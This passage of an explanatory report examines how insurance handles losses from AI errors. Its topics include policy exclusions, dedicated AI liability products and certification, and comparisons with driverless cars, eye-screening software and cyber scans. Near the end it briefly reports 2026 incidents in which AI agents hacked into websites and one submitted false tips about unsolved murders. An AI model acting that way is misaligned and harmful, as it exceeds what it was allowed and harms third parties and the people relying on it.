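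The amount an insurer pays may depend on how it counts the claims. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May, report that repeated AI errors could count as one claim or many. Suppose the update costs 50 customers $500,000 each, and the policy has a $400,000 deductible and a $10 million limit for each claim. If the losses count as one claim, the insurer pays $10 million. If they count as 50 claims, it pays $100,000 on each, or $5 million.

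The developer might also try to recover from the company that supplied the reviewer, whose own insurance presumably covers AI errors, but contracts make this difficult. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap OpenAI's liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Under that cap, a developer that pays $500,000 a year for its reviewer could recover at most 2% of the $25 million.

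**Cyber insurance** covers security failures and privacy breaches. It could pay if the updated agent leaked customers' data, but probably not if the agent just did its job badly. An agent that broke into a stranger's network would be a harder case, because cyber coverage often depends on unauthorized access to a computer system, and insurers wrote these policies with outside attackers in mind. An agent may also do damage with permissions someone gave it. Still, cyber policies are the least likely of the four to contain an AI exclusion. Independent Agent's *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* finds the broad exclusions mostly in other lines, and Fenwick calls cyber the most stable source of AI cover for now.

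**Directors' and officers' insurance** wouldn't pay the people the agent harmed. It could pay if shareholders sued executives for replacing the panel without testing the AI first, or for telling investors that every update had a thorough safety review. An absolute exclusion would remove cover for both claims, because it applies to deficient AI practices and statements about AI.

Executives' efforts to disclose problems might even count against them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny this cover because of a safety issue that staff had reported internally under the industry's voluntary accord. He thought this would give the accord more force. It could also discourage employees from putting concerns in writing.

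Any of these disputes would depend on records of what the AI reviewer did. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that attorney-client privilege did not protect a set of AI chats, although the reasoning suggested that it might protect work directed by a lawyer. An injured person's lawyer could therefore probably obtain a reviewer's routine logs. Insurers could use the same logs to show that an exclusion applied.

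### Answers on the application

Even without an AI exclusion, the insurer might cancel the policy retroactively if the developer misdescribed its review process. Hopkins suggests that underwriters ask who would check an AI's output and what qualifications they have.

The harder case is a developer that answers truthfully in January and dismisses the panel in April. Because the answer was true when given, the insurer would need a policy term requiring notice of the change. At the next renewal, however, the developer must answer again, and repeating last year's answer would be a false statement.

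The risk differs among the four policies because each may have its own application. Technology errors and omissions insurers have the strongest reason to ask about testing and release decisions, so a wrong answer could easily affect the price. A cyber application mainly covers security controls, and its answers would matter most if the defect let data escape. Directors' and officers' insurers may rely on what the company has told investors. A general liability insurer that never asked about AI would have trouble claiming that the developer misled it. Insurers that ask more questions will therefore learn more about AI reviewers and have more grounds to refuse a claim.

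### Tables of what insurance covers

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market. They listed 55 AI threats and 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions, for a total of 1,430 combinations. Three people independently classified each combination from public material current to May 2026, using language models to help find sources and check consistency. They discussed disagreements and generally chose the more cautious classification when they couldn't resolve one.

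| Classification | Combinations | Share of all 1,430 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer expressly covers the threat | 243 | 17.0% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% |
| Not applicable, or no public position | 969 | 67.8% |

Of the 461 combinations with some position, 52.7% were expressly covered. Leung and colleagues call this figure an upper bound because the study counted a threat as covered if an insurer's product page named it, even when nobody had seen the policy. The figure also does not measure the share of AI losses that insurance would pay for.

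The choice of rows and columns also affects the totals. Fourteen of the 26 items are AI insurance products, which the next section describes, and only six are older lines of insurance. General liability is not among those six, although three of the exclusions apply to it. The study also counted Verisk's endorsement as excluding only the three threats that its public wording directly names, though Leung and colleagues expect it to apply more widely in practice.

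Another table gives nearly the opposite impression. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, adapted it from work by Aon to compare 14 AI risks with eight lines of insurance. CSIS reports that 90 of the 112 cells are marked "Excluded" and uses the table to illustrate insurers' retreat from AI. But different policies are supposed to cover different losses, so even if each risk were fully covered by exactly one line, 98 cells, or 87.5%, would still show no cover.

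Neither table weights its cells by how many companies buy a policy or how much they lose. Public policy wordings also can't show which endorsements a particular customer accepted, what its broker negotiated, or how an insurer handles claims. Answering the question for the hypothetical developer would require its actual policies, its insurance applications and the facts of the accident.

### A brake on careless use, or a withdrawal?

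Whether an exclusion makes a company more careful depends partly on how much it has to lose. The table shows the average yearly loss the hypothetical developer would bear itself, excluding premiums, at the same miss rates of 10% for the panel and 30% for the AI.

| Developer's position | With the human panel | With the AI reviewer | Extra loss from using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover at a flat premium | $0 | $0 | $0 |
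| No cover, and able to pay $25 million | $2 million | $6 million | $4 million |
| No cover, and only $5 million in assets | $0.4 million | $1.2 million | $0.8 million |

Suppose the panel costs $1.5 million a year more than the AI. A fully insured developer saves money by dismissing the panel. A wealthy developer without cover would keep it, so an exclusion improves safety compared with insurance that ignores how the company reviews its products. The start-up would dismiss the panel anyway, and the people it harmed would recover at most $5 million of their $25 million in losses. An exclusion does the least good when the company is judgment-proof, which is also when victims most need the company to be insured.

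The company must also know that the exclusion exists. If Kenneally is right that most companies have not noticed that they lost cover, the exclusion can't yet be influencing many of their decisions.

CSIS calls the current pattern "regulating by withdrawal" and emphasizes that more than the cover is lost. An insurer that will not pay for AI losses has no financial reason to inspect or test the reviewer, or to offer a discount for keeping the panel. An absolute exclusion also applies equally to developers with and without careful human review.

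CSIS goes further and argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. That hasn't happened with AI yet. In the Gallagher survey, 63% of organizations had AI in operation in 2026, up from 45% a year earlier. But most of them probably still had silent cover, so the figure is weak evidence of what they would do without it.

Brokers may limit how far insurers withdraw from covering AI risks. In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that AI exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Marsh's chief executive said there had been very few claims so far. Marsh represents the companies that buy insurance and has a commercial interest in keeping their cover broad, but its size could make it expensive for an insurer to impose an exclusion alone.

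If Marsh succeeds, its clients will keep their silent cover, and insurers will continue to pay for risks they seldom ask about. Trout and colleagues consider both silent cover and the growing exclusions unfit for AI agents. Both also tend to leave the reviewer uninspected, because an insurer providing silent cover may owe millions for a false clearance without having asked about the reviewer, while one with an absolute exclusion has no need to ask.

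## What AI liability insurance can be bought today?

A company whose ordinary policy excludes AI can sometimes buy separate insurance that expressly covers losses caused by AI, called affirmative AI cover. The market is so small that Joerg Proeve, who advises insurers, names its early sellers in a few paragraphs of Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. Most public information about their terms comes from the sellers' web pages and press releases, which advertise the policies and leave out much of the policy wording.

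### What the policies pay for

The reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI models since 2018, when it covered one that detects fraud. Its *aiSure* product page describes cover for three kinds of loss. AI vendors can insure a guarantee they give customers about how well a model performs. Companies that use AI can insure their own losses when a model does worse than expected. Both can insure against lawsuits over discrimination, copyright infringement or hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Munich Re can pay on a guarantee even if nobody is legally at fault, so part of this cover isn't ordinary liability insurance.

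Armilla AI sells something closer to a conventional liability policy, to customers ranging from growing AI companies to Fortune 1000 companies. The claims it covers include financial losses from a model's errors, harmful or misleading output, wrong decisions by AI agents, leaks of private data and damage to property (Armilla AI, 2026). The policy also covers investigations under AI laws, and it pays before the customer's other policies do. Armilla and the insurer Chaucer sell a package that combines this policy with Chaucer's cyber and technology errors cover. According to Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage as reinsurers struggle*, the two insurers agree in advance how to divide a loss. This should prevent some of the disputes that arise when a company's policies overlap.

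Testudo insures companies that use generative AI against other people's claims over what the AI produces, including the legal costs. Atrium, an insurer that backs Testudo, says the policy is for claims that general liability insurance may no longer cover.

The boiler insurer HSB now offers small and medium-sized businesses AI liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, the same harms that Verisk's broadest exclusion removes from general liability policies. In one of HSB's examples, a cleaning robot misreads its surroundings and hits a customer. HSB sells this cover only through other insurers, which add it to their business policies, according to Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*.

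The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies an AI agent before arranging insurance for it. Fortune (2025) gives an example of an agent failure in which a sales agent exposes customers' personal information. AIUC's first public customer was ElevenLabs, whose AI voice agents handle tasks such as customer support and scheduling.

These policies cover an AI's mistakes, but none of the sellers specifically advertises cover for a bad safety review. That may not matter to the hypothetical developer, because its product is an AI agent. If a defective update made the agent misdirect customers' payments, Armilla's cover for agent failures would seem to apply whether a person or an AI had approved the update.

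The manufacturer of heating controllers has a harder case, because its product contains no AI and an AI only cleared it for release. HSB covers injuries "arising from the business' AI usage", according to Jones in *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*. The manufacturer could argue that the fire arose from its use of an AI reviewer. The loose wording would help it here, although similar wording in an exclusion helps the insurer.

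### How much they pay, and who bears the loss

Munich Re pays aiSure claims itself. Armilla and Testudo are coverholders, firms that insurers at Lloyd's of London authorize to sell and underwrite policies for them. Proeve describes AIUC as a coverholder too. The insurers behind a coverholder bear the losses.

| Seller | Highest limit stated | Who bears the losses | Evidence the underwriter uses |
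|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | $50 million | Munich Re | A review of how the customer built the model, and data on its past performance |
| Armilla | $25 million | Lloyd's insurers, including Chaucer, Axis and Convex | Tests of the AI system, outside audits and certificates |
| Testudo | $9.25 million | Apollo, Atrium and QBE | Data on AI lawsuits, regulation and incidents |
| AIUC | Not stated | Beazley, according to Proeve | Certification under AIUC-1, its own standard |
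| HSB | Not stated, but partner insurers can approve up to $100,000 themselves | Not stated | Not stated |

Armilla's limit applies to all of a customer's claims together (Armilla AI, *Your AI product passed technical due diligence*), so a single false clearance that caused a $25 million loss would use up the hypothetical developer's cover. Testudo's limit would leave $15.75 million of the same loss uninsured.

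The sellers also learn very different things about their customers. Writing on Armilla's behalf, Dawson and Wahl (2026) explain in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* that its underwriters use outside evaluations and evidence that a company follows ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Testudo collects data on AI litigation. These data can show what uses of AI lead to lawsuits, though Proeve considers them thin. They also wouldn't include a dangerous product that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

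HSB's product page doesn't mention any inspection or test of the customer's AI, although the company became known for inspecting boilers. Premiums may be too small to pay for one. Early boiler owners paid up to 1.5% of the insured amount each year. At that rate, a $100,000 policy would bring in $1,500 a year, which wouldn't buy much expert testing.

Many technology companies buy ordinary errors and omissions insurance with an AI endorsement. Proeve reports that insurers price it by revenue, number of employees, industry and past claims, without evaluating how the AI behaves. As with cyber insurance, a premium set this way wouldn't rise at first if a developer switched to a worse reviewer.

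### How Munich Re insures a model's performance

Munich Re insures what its presentation to actuaries calls "the risk of errors above expectation" (Munich Re (2023)). It sets a price in roughly this way:

1. It examines how the customer built the model and maintains it. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions training data that don't represent real use, changes in the incoming data, and weak monitoring as possible problems.
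2. It studies the model's record, including stress tests and how performance varies over time and between groups of cases.
3. It estimates how likely the model is to reach each level of performance in future. Emerj, in an interview with Munich Re's Michael Berger, reports that the company uses this estimate to set the threshold for a guarantee.
4. If the model's measured performance falls short of the threshold, the policy pays.

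The last step can be quick because the parties agree on the measurement beforehand. Mosaic, a Bermudian insurer, sells cover of up to €15 million with Munich Re on this basis. Reinsurance News reports that the arrangement lets insurers settle claims without long investigations.

One of Munich Re's own examples is a car manufacturer that uses AI for final quality control. Suppose, with invented figures, that a factory makes 1,000 faulty cars a year and its AI inspector usually misses 2% of them. The policy pays for missed faults above a threshold of 3%, and each one costs the factory $20,000. If the miss rate rises to 5%, Munich Re pays

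$$(0.05 - 0.03) \times 1{,}000 \times \$20{,}000 = \$400{,}000.$$

The threshold works like a deductible, so the factory bears the other $600,000. If there is a 5% chance of such a year and the miss rate otherwise stays below 3%, the pure premium is $20,000.

Munich Re also describes a guarantee without such a threshold, which pays for every fraudulent transaction that a fraud detection model misses. Even a good model will miss some, so the premium has to include those expected losses, and the moral hazard is greater.

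The method works best when there are many cases and someone eventually learns the right answer. The factory, for example, can count the faulty cars that customers bring back. Munich Re recommends aiSure for frequent, small losses.

The hypothetical developer produces fewer than one defective update a year, each capable of causing $25 million of harm. Its chance of releasing no defective update in a given year is about 92% if its reviewer misses 10% of defects, and still about 79% if the reviewer misses 30%. A year without a defective release would hardly help Munich Re tell the two reviewers apart, so the insurer would have to rely on test cases.

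Past performance is also less useful once the model changes. Data Science Conversations' notes on an interview about Munich Re's products list limited historical data and declining performance over time among the difficulties of insuring AI. They also mention accumulation risk from customers that use similar foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products.

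### AIUC-1, a standard with repeated tests

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that AIUC first released in 2025 and revises every quarter. The January 2026 version, reproduced in LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, has 49 controls covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. One requires safeguards against hallucinations, and another requires qualified third parties to test for hallucinations at least every three months.

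Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the first firm authorized to audit companies against the standard, describes the certification process:

1. AIUC collects a company's policies and technical documents and looks for gaps.
2. It helps the company fill them.
3. It tests the agent with attacks and other situations modeled on real threats.
4. An independent auditor decides whether the company meets the standard.

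The process usually takes four to eight weeks. The audit is annual and the technical tests are at least quarterly, according to *axigetik*, a sales listing from the consultancy Cabahu. This schedule suits fast-changing AI products better than an annual questionnaire does.

AIUC-1 differs from ISO 42001, the management standard that Armilla accepts as evidence, mainly in its tests. ISO 42001 requires reliability testing but sets no passing score and doesn't mention hallucinations, while AIUC-1 requires certain scores. Trout and colleagues liken this to the difference between asking whether a car has brakes and measuring how quickly it stops. Trout works for AIUC, a conflict that he and his co-authors disclose, and they concede that AIUC-1 is more burdensome and keeps changing.

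ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk. The company says the tests confirmed that its agents were robust, but its announcement doesn't include the number of failed tests. If AIUC divided the tests evenly, each category had about 417. An agent that fails one in 1,000 such tests on average would still have about a two-in-three chance of passing all 417.

ElevenLabs also says its built-in safeguards can take customers up to 75% of the way to certification for agents they build on its platform. One customer was certified in four weeks. Shared safeguards reduce the work of certification, but a flaw in one could affect many certified agents at once.

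Proeve objects that an evaluation is not independent when the same firm also insures the AI. Boiler insurers also inspected what they insured, but they paid for anything their inspectors missed. AIUC writes the standard, helps the customer meet it and runs the tests, but Proeve reports that Beazley bears the losses. If so, AIUC may lose little money when a certified agent causes harm, unless its own income depends on claims. The independent auditor reduces this problem more for policies and procedures than for the technical tests that AIUC runs itself.

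### Do underwriters ask who judged the system safe?

AIUC-1, in the January 2026 version, doesn't require a company to disclose whether a person or an AI produced its safety assessments. Three controls come close:

- **Testing before deployment (C002).** The company must test any change that needs formal review or approval. The control doesn't specify whether a person must judge the results.
- **Accountability (E004).** Each such change needs a named person in charge, and the company must keep a record of the approval and its supporting evidence. An AI's verdict could be that evidence.
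- **Checks on suppliers (E006).** The company must examine how the supplier of its underlying model handles data, security and legal compliance. The control doesn't ask how the supplier decided that the model was safe.

The hypothetical developer could therefore dismiss its human panel, have a manager sign whatever the AI reviewer cleared, and probably keep its certificate. An auditor who read the approval records carefully might notice, but the three controls would not prohibit this. The outside tests offer some protection because they examine the agent itself, no matter who approved it. But a developer that ships 40 updates a year releases about ten between quarterly tests.

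Munich Re asks about the model's development and its record of errors. Calculating an error rate requires the right answers, and Munich Re doesn't state in its public description of its method whether a person has to supply them. If a second AI supplied them, the rate would show only how often the two AIs disagreed.

Munich Re's method can still apply directly to an AI that judges safety. The car manufacturer's AI inspector decides whether a car is fit to leave the factory, and Munich Re will insure that decision. This is the closest product on sale to insurance for an AI safety assessment, although the AI judges cars rather than other AI systems.

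The questions that Trout and colleagues recommend for underwriters go further than either method. They cover how much human oversight an agent has, who manages AI risk and what that person knows, and ideally how often people override the agent. An override rate near zero might mean that the agent is excellent or that nobody is checking it. Asking the same thing about an AI reviewer would help show whether a developer still had a real human check.

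Underwriters may themselves come to depend on AI assessments. Trout and colleagues suggest using AI agents to help underwrite AI, because careful assessment by hand is too slow and expensive for many customers. For example, a person who spent five minutes judging each of the ElevenLabs tests would need about 486 hours, or roughly 12 working weeks. If an AI judged them instead, its blind spots could affect both the certificate and the premium.

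The insurer could also exclude losses caused by faults in a shared model. Trout and colleagues recommend this for now, since three companies supply more than 80% of the foundation models that businesses use. Such an exclusion could remove cover when an AI reviewer cleared a dangerous update because of a flaw in its underlying model. Trout and colleagues admit that without good technical records, it is often impossible to tell such a flaw from a customer's mistake in setting up the system.

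### The gap at the top of the market

Insurers that specialize in AI estimate that the largest AI companies face potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the October 2026 Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times. These insurers benefit if developers believe such estimates, but even $10 billion, the low end, far exceeds the available cover. Munich Re's $50 million limit is 0.5% of that amount. If a developer could combine it with the highest limits from Armilla and Testudo, it would have $84.25 million, still less than 1%.

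George Lewin-Smith, who runs Testudo, told the newspaper that the biggest developers were able and willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Trout and colleagues think much larger limits are possible by 2030 if insurers cooperate.

Little is publicly known about OpenAI's and Anthropic's insurance. Brokers told the Journal that AI companies have the usual corporate policies, such as general liability and cyber insurance, but that claims could exceed the limits. Insurers are also selling specialty policies to major AI companies, according to the article, which does not give the buyers' names or the amounts.

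A large developer could pay a $50 million claim itself, so the payout may not be its main reason for buying such a policy. The Journal explains that even a small policy can reassure investors and regulators, because it shows that an outsider has examined the risk and will cover some of it. This could give an insurer some influence over a developer's safety practices, though the developer could still operate without the policy.

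Several incidents in 2026 have drawn attention to the lack of cover. The Journal mentions agents that hacked into websites and one that submitted false tips about unsolved murders. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, says the planned share offerings of Anthropic and OpenAI are also drawing attention to it. New shareholders would have good reason to ask which losses each company would bear itself, and executives would have more reason to worry about shareholder lawsuits.

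Both developments should increase demand, but the evidence so far consists mostly of statements from people who sell or arrange insurance. Incidents can also make insurers less willing to offer cover, as happened with terrorism insurance after 2001.

Smaller AI vendors may feel more pressure to buy. Armilla reports that Fortune 1000 companies are starting to require AI insurance in their contracts with suppliers. It also cites a Geneva Association survey in which 90% of 600 corporate insurance buyers indicated a need for generative AI cover. Buyers who indicate a need may not pay for cover, and Armilla has an interest in both claims. But if such contract terms became common, a vendor that no insurer would cover could lose its largest customers.

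### Premiums, claims and safety results

Proeve describes the total premium for dedicated AI liability insurance as "immaterial". The sellers announce limits, backers and sometimes customers, but not how many claims they have paid or how much those claims cost. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a loss ratio or tell whether the prices are reasonable.

The lack of claims data also makes it hard to know whether the underwriters' tests are useful. Fortune reports that AIUC's prices reflect how safe a system is, which would reward safer customers if the tests predict losses. Proeve says he has seen no public demonstration linking an AI's test results to the frequency and cost of claims. He quotes a June 2026 report by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker that itself helped arrange the insurers behind Testudo. The report found that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting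 and are not fit for that purpose".

AIUC's founders acknowledge in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) that good risk models for the most advanced AI systems are missing, and that insurers can't effectively reward good behavior without them. AIUC is one of the companies trying to build such models.

Trout and colleagues want regulators to make insurers report how many affirmative AI policies they sell, and the premiums and loss ratios on those policies, as the NAIC did for cyber insurance. These figures would show whether the market was growing and profitable. They wouldn't show whether insured AI systems cause less harm than similar uninsured ones. That comparison is missing for AI, as it is for boilers and cyber insurance.

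## Where do insurers already price reliance on a machine's judgment?

Insurers have seen few claims involving AI agents, but they know more about software that drives cars, examines eyes and scans computer networks for weaknesses. In each case, people act on the software's conclusions, and an insurer may have to pay when those conclusions are wrong. In cyber insurance, the insurer also relies on the software's conclusions.

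### Claims against cars without drivers

In 2023 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, and the reinsurer Swiss Re published *Comparative safety performance*, a study comparing liability claims against Waymo's cars with claims against people driving private cars. The figures for human drivers came from over 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles of driving between 2016 and 2021, according to Insurance Journal (2023). The study adjusted these figures for zip code and for who was responsible. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims.

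The 100% reduction in injury claims is less impressive than it sounds, because the cars had driven only 3.8 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) describes a follow-up covering 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, reductions of 88% and 92%. These percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 75 property damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. At that rate, human drivers would have had only about four injury claims in the first study's 3.8 million miles.

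The follow-up also compared Waymo with people driving recent cars with driver-assistance features. The reductions were nearly as large, at 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles don't explain much of the difference.

Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, and Swiss Re may want to reinsure such fleets. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a crash-testing institute that US car insurers fund, has since done its own study of federal crash data from 2021 to 2024. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles of the kind people normally report to the police, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (Jacobs, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent (ConsumerAffairs, *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*). The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only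 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, it was 4% higher.

Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* points out that the institute's result depends on only 64 driverless Waymo crashes. Waymo also drove on slower roads. Half of its crashes happened where the speed limit was under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

The average human driver is the right comparison for setting a car insurer's prices, even though that average includes people who are drunk or half asleep, because the insurer already covers them. Including them matters if the question is whether software drives better than a sober, attentive person.

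Waymo's failure rate also depends heavily on what counts as a failure:

| What counts | Miles studied | Number per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash in the federal reports that Jang used | 116 million | 5.59 |
| A crash that people would normally report to the police | About 50 million | 1.28 |
| A liability claim for injury or property damage | 25.3 million | 0.43 |

The periods differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the first rate is about 13 times the last. An underwriter who asks a developer how often its AI reviewer fails would first have to agree with the developer on which defects count.

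### From a crash rate to a premium

Many insurers think it's too early to charge less for automated driving. NAMIC, a trade association for mutual insurers, wants credible data on how often automated cars crash, how badly, why, and what repairs cost (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

"Credible" has a technical meaning in insurance. When an insurer has a little data about one customer and more about a group of similar ones, it can estimate the customer's risk as a weighted average:

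$$\text{estimate} = Z \times \text{own rate} + (1 - Z) \times \text{group rate}, \qquad Z = \frac{w}{w + K}.$$

Here $w$ is the amount of experience, such as miles driven. $K$ is large when the differences within the group are mostly luck, and small when they are mostly real. A customer with no record gets the group's rate, and its own record counts for more as it gains experience.

Jang applied this formula to 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026, treating each of the four cities as a customer. Phoenix had 2.90 crashes per million miles over 46.6 million miles. The formula gave Phoenix's own record a weight of 0.455, which raised its estimate to 4.37, closer to the group's average of 5.59. Austin had 10.15 crashes per million miles, but over only 7.3 million miles. Its own record got a weight of 0.115, which lowered its estimate to 6.12.

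These weights imply that $K$, the distance at which a city's own record would get half the weight, is about 56 million miles. Waymo's San Francisco fleet drove about 3.3 million miles a month, so a fleet of that size with no prior miles would take about 17 months to reach $K$.

The software may not stay the same for that long. Jang points out that the traditional formula assumes a roughly stable risk, whereas each new release of the driving software changes the risk abruptly. In Jang's more elaborate model, crash rates varied more between software versions than between cities. This estimate is rough because the data cover only three versions, but it suggests that an insurer should consider a car's software version before its location.

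The same model can estimate the crash rate in a city before Waymo has a usable record there. For Miami, the 95% range is 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a 250-fold spread. The middle estimate, 0.68, looks too low compared with the four-city average of 5.59. It apparently leaves out the effect of the software version behind most of the crashes, which raises the rate to about six times the baseline by the model's estimate. No insurer could base a competitive premium on this range alone. An underwriter would know even less about a new AI reviewer with no record anywhere.

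### An insurer that charges less when software drives

In January 2026, Lemonade, a US insurer that sells mainly through an app, began charging Tesla owners in Arizona about 50% less for each mile driven with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software switched on. It extended the offer to Oregon and, in June, to Colorado, according to Recamara (2026), in *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*. Lemonade connects to the car through Tesla's systems and counts miles driven with and without FSD separately, so drivers don't have to report them. The car must have recent hardware and a minimum version of Tesla's software.

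Suppose the normal charge is 6 cents a mile, and a customer drives 12,000 miles a year, 9,000 of them with FSD on. The mileage part of the premium falls from $720 to $450. Lemonade says its pricing also accounts for the software version, and that it will cut prices further as Tesla's updates make the cars safer.

To justify the discount, Lemonade cites Tesla's own figures, which show seven times fewer major collisions with FSD. That would be a reduction of about 86%, so a 50% discount leaves the insurer some room for error. Lemonade may need that room, because drivers choose when to switch the software on. If they use it mostly on easy roads, those miles will have fewer crashes even if FSD drives no better than they do. An AI reviewer's record could mislead an insurer in the same way if the developer gave the AI the simple updates and human reviewers the difficult ones.

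The discount could also change the risk it is based on. Cheaper miles encourage customers to use FSD more, perhaps on roads where it performs worse. FSD (Supervised), as the product is formally called, requires the driver to keep watching the road, so Lemonade is pricing a person and software together. Its estimate could be wrong if drivers trusted the software and stopped paying attention. A human panel that approved whatever an AI had cleared would present the same problem.

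### The British rule on who pays first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires a car's motor insurer to compensate people hurt in an accident the car causes while driving itself. The injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

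The Act applies only when nobody needs to control or monitor the car, so the ordinary rules cover accidents involving supervised systems. It also lets an insurer limit what it pays policyholders for their own injuries if they made forbidden software changes or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety, though the insurer must still pay other people the car hits.

The Act leaves it to the motor insurer, which has lawyers and engineers, to find out why the software failed, so the injured person doesn't have to. It also spares the victim a wait while several insurers dispute whether the harm arose from AI, which could happen after a false clearance under an ordinary business policy. In return, the motor insurer takes on a new risk. It bears the loss itself if it can't show that the manufacturer was at fault, so it has a strong reason to want the car's data.

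### An eye exam without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR, checks photographs of the retina for signs of this damage. Medical Device Network reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared it to give a result without a specialist interpreting the images. A clinic's existing staff can take the photographs after a little training, and the patient gets the result during the visit.

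This is reliance in the strict sense, because the clinic acts on the software's answer and nobody else examines the images. The maker, Digital Diagnostics, says it "assumes liability" for how its algorithms perform. By comparison, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a year's payments.

The promise shifts losses from the clinic and its doctors' insurers to Digital Diagnostics. Its value depends on the company's assets and malpractice insurance, and little is publicly known about the limit or price of that insurance. The promise covers only the algorithms, so a clinic could still face a claim if its staff took poor photographs or if nobody arranged treatment after a positive result.

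Most medical AI leaves the doctor responsible. The American College of Radiology wrote in a 2022 blog post, *Who Is Responsible and Liable*, that no radiology software could then legally make a diagnosis alone in the United States, so the radiologist remained responsible. It expected developers to bear more of the risk if such software arrived. The founder of Digital Diagnostics and co-authors from Stanford and Harvard have also written about liability for autonomous AI in a peer-reviewed article, which the company publicized (Digital Diagnostics, 2023). The founder has a commercial interest in the question, because doctors have little reason to buy a machine if they would be blamed for its mistakes.

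The risk a malpractice insurer covers depends greatly on whether a doctor reads the image or just passes on the software's result. If the doctor reads it, the insurer is still mostly covering the doctor's skill, which it has long experience of pricing. If the doctor just passes on the result, the insurer needs to know how often the software is wrong and whether the clinic uses it only as the FDA allowed.

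Eye screening produces many more mistakes to learn from than the hypothetical developer's reviews do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chain of clinics screens 10,000 patients a year, 5% of them have serious disease, and the software misses 10% of those. The software would wrongly clear 50 patients a year.

But the clinics wouldn't automatically learn about those 50. A patient with a positive result goes to a specialist, who soon discovers any false alarm. A patient with a negative result goes home, and a missed disease might not come to light until the next exam or until the patient's sight gets worse. Ordinary use therefore reveals false alarms much faster than false clearances, although a liability insurer needs to learn about the false clearances sooner. To measure them, the clinics would have to pay specialists to re-read a sample of the negative results. Similarly, to learn its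 AI reviewer's miss rate, a developer would have to pay people to re-examine updates that the reviewer had passed.

### Insurers that rely on a scan

A cyber insurer's questionnaire works only if applicants know the answers. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) gives the example of a question about annual spending on IT security. Many companies can't answer it accurately because they approve one large IT budget without separating out security.

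An automated scan examines the parts of an applicant's network that anyone on the internet can reach, so it doesn't need the applicant's help. It may find outdated software, a login page that should be private, or traffic suggesting that criminals already control a computer inside the network. The scanning program turns these findings into a score, which the insurer can use to set a price, require a repair or refuse the application. If no person separately checks the applicant's security, the insurer is relying on a machine's judgment about safety. When the scan misses a serious weakness, the insurer charges too little for cover and pays any resulting claims.

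Scans can collect a lot of data. In *Risky Business*, Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest (2019) used 3.2 billion measurements of nearly 37,000 organizations, or about 86,000 each, all from 2015. The data came from BitSight, a company that sells security ratings and employed one of the authors. Even so, Edwards and colleagues claim only that their measures "may be related to" an organization's overall security.

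An insurer needs to know whether companies with bad scores go on to make more or larger claims. Testing this requires claims records, which insurers rarely share. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment* comes closer to answering the question. It finds that some information available from outside a company, including measures drawn from customer reviews, has a statistically significant relationship with its cyber risk, though the relationship may be too weak to be useful.

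The customer reviews also show that improving a good predictor may not improve safety. Perhaps badly run companies have both angry customers and weak security. An insurer could then reasonably charge a company more for having bad reviews, but better reviews wouldn't make the company harder to hack. An insurer that wants to reduce harm has to reward the precautions themselves, as the insurers of Michigan's gas stations did when they gave discounts for better tanks.

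A score can also be good enough for pricing and far too weak for a safety decision. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10,000 companies apply for cover, 200 of them will have a claim within a year, and each claim costs $200,000. A scan sorts the applicants like this:

| Scan result | Companies | Claims | Chance of a claim | Pure premium for each company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | $12,000 |
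| Cleared | 9,000 | 140 | 1.6% | $3,111 |

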